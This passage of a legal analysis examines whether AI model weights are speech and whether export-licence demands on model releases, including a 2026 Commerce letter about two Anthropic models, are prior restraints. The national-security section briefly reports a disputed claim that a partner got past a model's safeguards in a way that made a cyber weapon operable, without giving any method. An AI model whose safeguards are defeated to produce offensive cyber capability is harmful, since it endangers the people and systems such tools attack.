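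The company lost because its complaint lacked detail about the files. The company listed file formats and asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but did not explain which files could go into a printer, how people used them or what ideas they conveyed. The trial judge had invited the company to add details, and it declined. Krause left open whether gun design files are speech and did not address prior restraint. Stagg's secrecy about its slides similarly weakened its case, and both cases suggest that publishers cannot expect a court to protect material they will not describe.

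Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concluded that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protection by confirming that code can be speech. The early evidence is less encouraging. In *CTRLPew v. Chiu* two weeks later, a federal trial court in Florida called the approach persuasive, applied the same five considerations, and refused temporary relief because the complaint lacked the necessary facts.

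### The petition to the Supreme Court

On 10 August 2026, Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, asked the Supreme Court to review whether New Jersey's federal court should have returned the case to Texas and whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more" (No. 26-184). The Court could therefore take the case to decide only the transfer question, without discussing code.

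Defense Distributed argues that the Third Circuit asked its questions about code in the wrong order. Threats and incitement also have practical effects, but courts treat them as speech and then ask whether the government may punish them. If courts consider function when deciding whether code is speech, a plaintiff must explain unfamiliar technology in expert detail before any evidence has been gathered, and may lose without the government having to justify anything. This is a serious problem in a prior restraint case, where the government normally bears the burden of justification.

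But the petition overstates the conflict between the courts. It says the Third Circuit denied coverage to code, when the court found only that this complaint did not establish coverage. It also cites the Second Circuit and the District of Columbia's appeals court as support, but the Second Circuit's decision in *Corley* excludes communication with a computer, and the government had conceded the point in the District of Columbia case. The Third Circuit does disagree with one court about source code, but this case concerns design files that may not be source code.

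New Jersey at first waived its right to respond. On 24 September the Court asked for a response, which it usually does before taking a case but also does in many cases it turns down. The state filed its opposition on 25 November. As of 2 December, the docket for the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) showed no decision on whether to hear the case.

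### Applying the two tests to model weights

An AI developer that publishes a model usually releases a paper, source code that defines the architecture and runs the model, and the weights. The paper is ordinary speech. There is a good argument that the source code is speech under *Junger*, and probably under the Third Circuit's test if researchers use it to explain methods to one another. It is harder to decide whether the weights are speech, and nobody can run the model as trained without them.

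*Junger* does not settle whether model weights are speech, even in the Sixth Circuit. The court protected source code because programmers prefer to communicate in it, but few developers would explain how a model works by sharing billions of numbers rather than a paper or code. A court could still extend *Junger* to weights, because programmers do exchange them to study, test and modify each other's models. *Corley* may better support treating weights as speech, because the court did not require code to be in a language meant for people. However, it did rely on object code's ability to convey information that a person can understand.

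The Third Circuit's five considerations point both ways for a model that anyone may download.

| What the court considers | In favour of speech | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Specialists can open, analyse and alter the file | The file is further from human language than source code |
| Use in context | Researchers study how the model works | Most people who download it want to run it |
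| Who communicates with whom | A developer shares results with other developers | The file supplies numbers to a processor |
| Purpose | Publishing a scientific result | Supplying a working product |
| What it communicates | What a given method of training produces | No message that a reader could state |

The answer could therefore differ between a university laboratory that releases a small model for study and a company that releases a commercial one, even if the files look alike. Snuffle's source code was also easier to see as an explanation than most released models are, because Bernstein had left out the hash function and the code could not encrypt anything as submitted. A released model is usually ready to use with freely available software.

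### The dispute over protecting weights

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in 2024 that the First Amendment does not protect model weights, because they are instructions to a machine and people cannot read them. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, favour restricting the release of dangerous models, and think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

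In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit panel expressly left open whether object code is protected. Mark and Scher misread the case when they write that the court found object code unprotected because it instructs a machine and does not address people. *Corley* is better authority for their view because it held that communication with a computer is never speech, but it also protected object code that programmers exchange with each other.

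Being unreadable is not enough to disqualify model weights as speech. Nobody can read the data in a digital recording of a song, yet a law against distributing the recording would restrict speech. Opponents of protection can reply that a music player reproduces a song that somebody composed and performed, while a model's weights produce text that nobody has yet written. This seems a better argument against protection than unreadability, because it concerns whether anyone is saying something through the file.

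Supporters of protection have three answers. One is that weights model expressive material. Training adjusts the numbers until they capture patterns in a vast body of human writing, so the file is, in a sense, a detailed description of how people write. The Third Circuit has rejected a broad version of this claim, holding that information does not count as speech merely because someone distributes it. Weights also seem very different from a dictionary or a grammar book, because no person can read them as a description.

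A stronger argument rests on developers' choices about what a model is trained on, which requests it refuses, and what tone its answers take on disputed subjects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media platforms, Justice Barrett wrote that an algorithm may "simply implement human beings' inherently expressive choice" about what to show. Defense Distributed quotes the line to show that software can both carry out a task and express something. But in the same opinion, Barrett doubted whether that holds when a company leaves the judgment to an AI tool. The argument is much stronger against a law that dictates a model's output about politics than against one that restricts a model for its ability to find software flaws, since the developer may have made no expressive choice about that ability.

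The last answer relies on users' First Amendment right to receive information. The Second Amendment Foundation's members make this claim about gun files. On its own, the argument is circular because it assumes that weights are speech. An American developer would not need to rely on the rights of its readers abroad, because *Bernstein* rested on the author's right to speak rather than foreigners' right to hear him.

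A better version treats the model as a tool for making speech. Mark and Scher accept that the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with a model, but they deny that the model itself has speech rights. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, without needing to decide that ink is speech. A restriction on weights could similarly burden writers. The government would reply that the tax singled out the press, whereas a model can also write software and break into computers. It would add that people denied one model can usually write with another.

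## Whether a licence to release an AI model is a prior restraint

The first American export control on model weights was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. It covered the weights of the largest closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It exempted published weights because Commerce judged that the benefits of open release still outweighed the risks. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, law firms and policy analysts pointed out from the start that a developer could escape the rule by publishing its weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes what followed as a policy of non-enforcement.

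The second control was much narrower but had far more effect. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular transactions. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a new regulation. Anthropic needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, or to release either model to a foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign staff in the United States. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

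On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

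### The Legion suit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June in the federal trial court in Washington, DC. Legion built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to vacate the directive, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic is not a party.

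MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) lists only statutory claims. Legion alleges that Commerce exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind the EAR, and violated the Administrative Procedure Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which underlies most American sanctions. The emergency powers law bars controls on "informational materials", and Legion argues that this protects Fable. This is the suit's closest argument to a free speech claim, but Commerce relied on the 2018 Act, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the EAR have no equivalent limit.

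The government lifted the licence requirement a week after Legion sued, and there appears to have been no ruling since. The case may now be moot, as *Stagg* was, but Legion has a stronger argument against mootness than Stagg had. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), a suit over the No Fly List, the Supreme Court held that a government that abandons a challenged practice must show that it cannot reasonably be expected to resume it. Legion has no binding ruling like the one that protected Stagg, and lifting the requirement does not prevent Commerce from sending another letter.

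### Does the government act before publication?

Someone who wants to publish a model could argue that a licence requirement restrains speech in advance, that officials have too much discretion and face too little review, and that national security does not excuse these faults. The argument depends on model weights being speech, and no court has decided whether they are.

A licence requirement is by definition a restraint in advance, but the EAR do not currently require a licence to publish weights, because posting them on a public website without restrictions takes them outside the regulations. Anthropic sold access to Fable and Mythos and kept their weights secret, so Commerce could say that it had regulated a service to foreigners. Harvard Law Review suggests that the exclusion for published software gave Anthropic "a plausible out". This seems doubtful, since customers received answers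 from the model but never a copy of it.

The rules on gun files show how Commerce can narrow the exclusion. In 2018 the State Department settled with Defense Distributed and agreed to let it publish its files, and a group of states sued in *Washington v. U.S. Dep't of State* to stop the release. In January 2020 the two departments moved most civilian firearms, with their technical data, from ITAR to the EAR. This alone would have freed any file posted on a public website from licensing, so Commerce wrote an exception to the exclusion for files posted online that are ready to load into a 3D printer or similar machine to make a gun, or its frame or receiver. Commerce requires a licence to post such a file but not to print the same design in a book.

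Commerce could write a similar exception for weights that are ready to load into standard software and exceed some level of capability. A laboratory would then need permission to publish such a model, and the first premise would hold.

Informal pressure might also count as a prior restraint. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Yet on 26 June another developer limited its new models to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls this a "de facto" licensing system under a framework that the administration has not published. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a state commission had no power to ban books, but the Supreme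 Court treated its notices to booksellers as a prior restraint because they carried a threat of prosecution. A developer that cooperates willingly has no restraint to challenge. Any other developer would have to show a comparable threat, and the letter to Anthropic is some evidence of one.

### Discretion and review

Lutnick cited two provisions. One lets the government set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. But the requirement covered foreign persons from every country, and Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence use it feared.

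Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal framework plausible on its face but called the letter "standardless". He also noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber abilities. Anthropic was then suing the government because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Without standards, a court cannot easily tell whether the government acted because of the model or because of its dispute with Anthropic, which is the danger *Lakewood* addressed.

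Ordinary licence applications have some of the same faults. The EAR still set the 90-day timetable that applied when the *Bernstein* panel found the procedure inadequate. The 2018 Act also excludes most export control decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. States that challenged the transfer of gun files to Commerce won a temporary order in *State v. U.S. Dep't of State*, but the Ninth Circuit overturned it in 2021 because Congress had barred that kind of review. The exclusion is a serious obstacle to part of Legion's case, but it would not stop a First Amendment claim. That is one reason a future plaintiff might prefer to bring one.

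The government can answer that it restricts models for what they can do, not for what they express. If a court accepted that export licensing is content-neutral, the government would not need *Freedman*'s safeguards under *Thomas*, but it would still need adequate standards. But a letter to one company about two named products looks more like the order the government sought against the *New York Times* in 1971 than a park's permit system, although the government had to ask a judge for that order and can send a letter without one.

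### National security

The two sides disagree about how dangerous Fable was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic said that the technique exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models could also find. If Anthropic is right, the government could not meet the Pentagon Papers test, because an attacker without access to Fable could have used another model. The government would come closer if Sacks is right, although the damage would still depend on what an unknown user did next.

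Courts have very rarely found a danger great enough to justify a prior restraint. Mark and Scher discuss *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine from printing an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no appeals court ruled on the order.

Mark and Scher put more weight on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups, even about peaceful conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that speculative future harm can justify restricting the release of a model. This goes further than the case supports, because the Court stressed that the ban covered speech coordinated with or directed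 to foreign terrorist groups and left people free to speak independently. Someone who posts a model's weights publicly is not coordinating with anybody. *Holder* would better support an order stopping a company from serving a known hostile organisation.

Judges may defer to the government anyway. In September 2026 a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's national security reasons for excluding Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. That dispute was about what the military buys, which is very different from what a private person may publish, but the same court would hear any appeal in Legion's case.

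### Could Congress design a valid licence?

Mark and Scher think a licence to release a model's weights or sell access to it is an "administrative" prior restraint, which courts would probably permit. They regard a ban on publishing AI research as a classic prior restraint, which the government could rarely justify. Unless a licensing scheme were content-neutral, it would need clear standards, prompt decisions, judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. They concede that some safety tests would not be content-neutral, since testing for bioweapon instructions requires examining what the model writes, and that a court might then apply strict scrutiny.

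The proposal would require a developer to demonstrate that its model is safe before release, much as a drug company does, yet one of its four safeguards puts the burden of proof on the government. A court that applied *Freedman* could not accept both. The proposal therefore depends heavily on a finding that the tests are content-neutral or that weights are not speech. It also does not help to defend the June letter, which came with none of the four safeguards. Mark and Scher themselves think that agencies would need new legislation from Congress before they could license models.

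In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing regime for them should include First Amendment protections either way. This is a sensible precaution, because a scheme without safeguards could fail in its first serious lawsuit, perhaps just when the government had a good reason to use it.

One drawback of protections like those in *Freedman* and *Lakewood* is that officials would have to prove a danger in court within days or weeks, possibly with classified evidence. Nobody can recall a model after its release, but *Freedman* allows a brief restraint while the judge decides, which addresses much of that concern.

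### Four cases compared with *Stagg*

No court has applied *Stagg* to an AI model, so what follows is analysis rather than law. It also applies the Second Circuit's reading of ITAR to the EAR, which is worded differently.

A laboratory that posts new weights gets little help from *Stagg*, because the court left open whether a first publisher needs a licence. The laboratory probably does not need one under the current EAR, but Commerce could argue that the weights remain a controlled item until the upload is complete, so the upload is an export. Judge Failla took a similar view of uploads under ITAR, in a judgment the Second Circuit later vacated. If Commerce did demand a licence, the laboratory would be a much better plaintiff than Stagg P.C., because the rule would apply to it.

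**A mirror site reposts released weights.** This is the closest match to Stagg's case, because the site repeats what the public already has, as Stagg wanted to do with library books. On the court's reasoning, it would not matter whether anyone had authorised the first release. Under the EAR, it also would not matter that the site found the weights online, but *Stagg* left that point undecided for ITAR.

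Leaked weights are a harder case. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone put them on the internet about a week later. Commerce could argue that a leaked file is not available "without restrictions" on further distribution, as the EAR's exclusion requires. It could say the same of weights released under terms that limit who may redistribute them. A court that followed *Stagg* would ask whether the public can actually get the file. Requiring licences for mirror sites might achieve little in any case. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and would therefore aim export controls at other chokepoints.

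A fine-tuned model is a released model that someone has trained further to change its behaviour. Under *Stagg*'s distinction between form and content, converting weights to another file format is like changing a typeface, but fine-tuning produces new numbers and sometimes new abilities, so the result looks like new content. Compression is harder to classify because it rounds the numbers to let the model run on cheaper machines but leaves its behaviour much the same. Some developers publish only a small file of adjustments for users to add to the original model, in which case the original stays public and only the adjustments are new. These distinctions matter little under the current EAR, but they would matter a great deal if Commerce wrote an exception for weights like the one for gun files.

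**A company serves a closed model to foreign users.** This is the only one of the four cases that the government has acted against, and it is the furthest from *Stagg*. The company keeps its weights secret, so it repeats nothing already public. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* observes that the weights never leave the United States and that foreign users get access to a capability. The company also sells to particular foreign customers, which makes it similar to the exporters whom the Justice Department, in its 1981 opinion, thought the government could license.

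The company's better argument is that it exports nothing. Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power. Mayer Brown says Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

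Commerce has two possible replies. First, access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because rivals can train their own models on a closed model's answers (distillation). Harvard Law Review answers that people can also work backwards from object code to source code, yet the EAR do not count releasing object code as a deemed export. Second, Rozenshtein suggests that some outputs are themselves controlled technology, if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item such as a hacking tool. That could justify blocking those outputs, but it would justify blocking all foreign access only if the company's filters did not work. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the filters worked.

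If a court found that there was no export, it would rule for the company without reaching the First Amendment. The Second Circuit also did not reach the First Amendment in *Stagg*, though for different reasons.

### Who cites *Stagg* in arguments about AI

Few if any AI filings, public comments or articles seem to cite *Stagg*. Mayer Brown, Harvard Law Review and Rozenshtein analysed the June letter without mentioning *Stagg*. Mark and Scher use *Bernstein* for their First Amendment argument. EFF, the digital-rights group behind Bernstein's suit, cites its 1990s encryption litigation to argue against export controls on language models.

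The omission is understandable in a dispute about a closed model, but *Stagg* bears on who outside the AI companies has standing to bring First Amendment suits over frontier AI, a question the AI policy writer Dean Ball raised in June 2026 (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #5*). Under *Stagg*, a mirror site that Commerce had publicly warned would have a good claim to standing. Legion, as a customer, is in a weaker position because the licence requirement applied to Anthropic and not to Legion. Legion can show that it lost access to Fable, but a First Amendment claim would have to rest on its own right to receive information or to use the model for its own speech.
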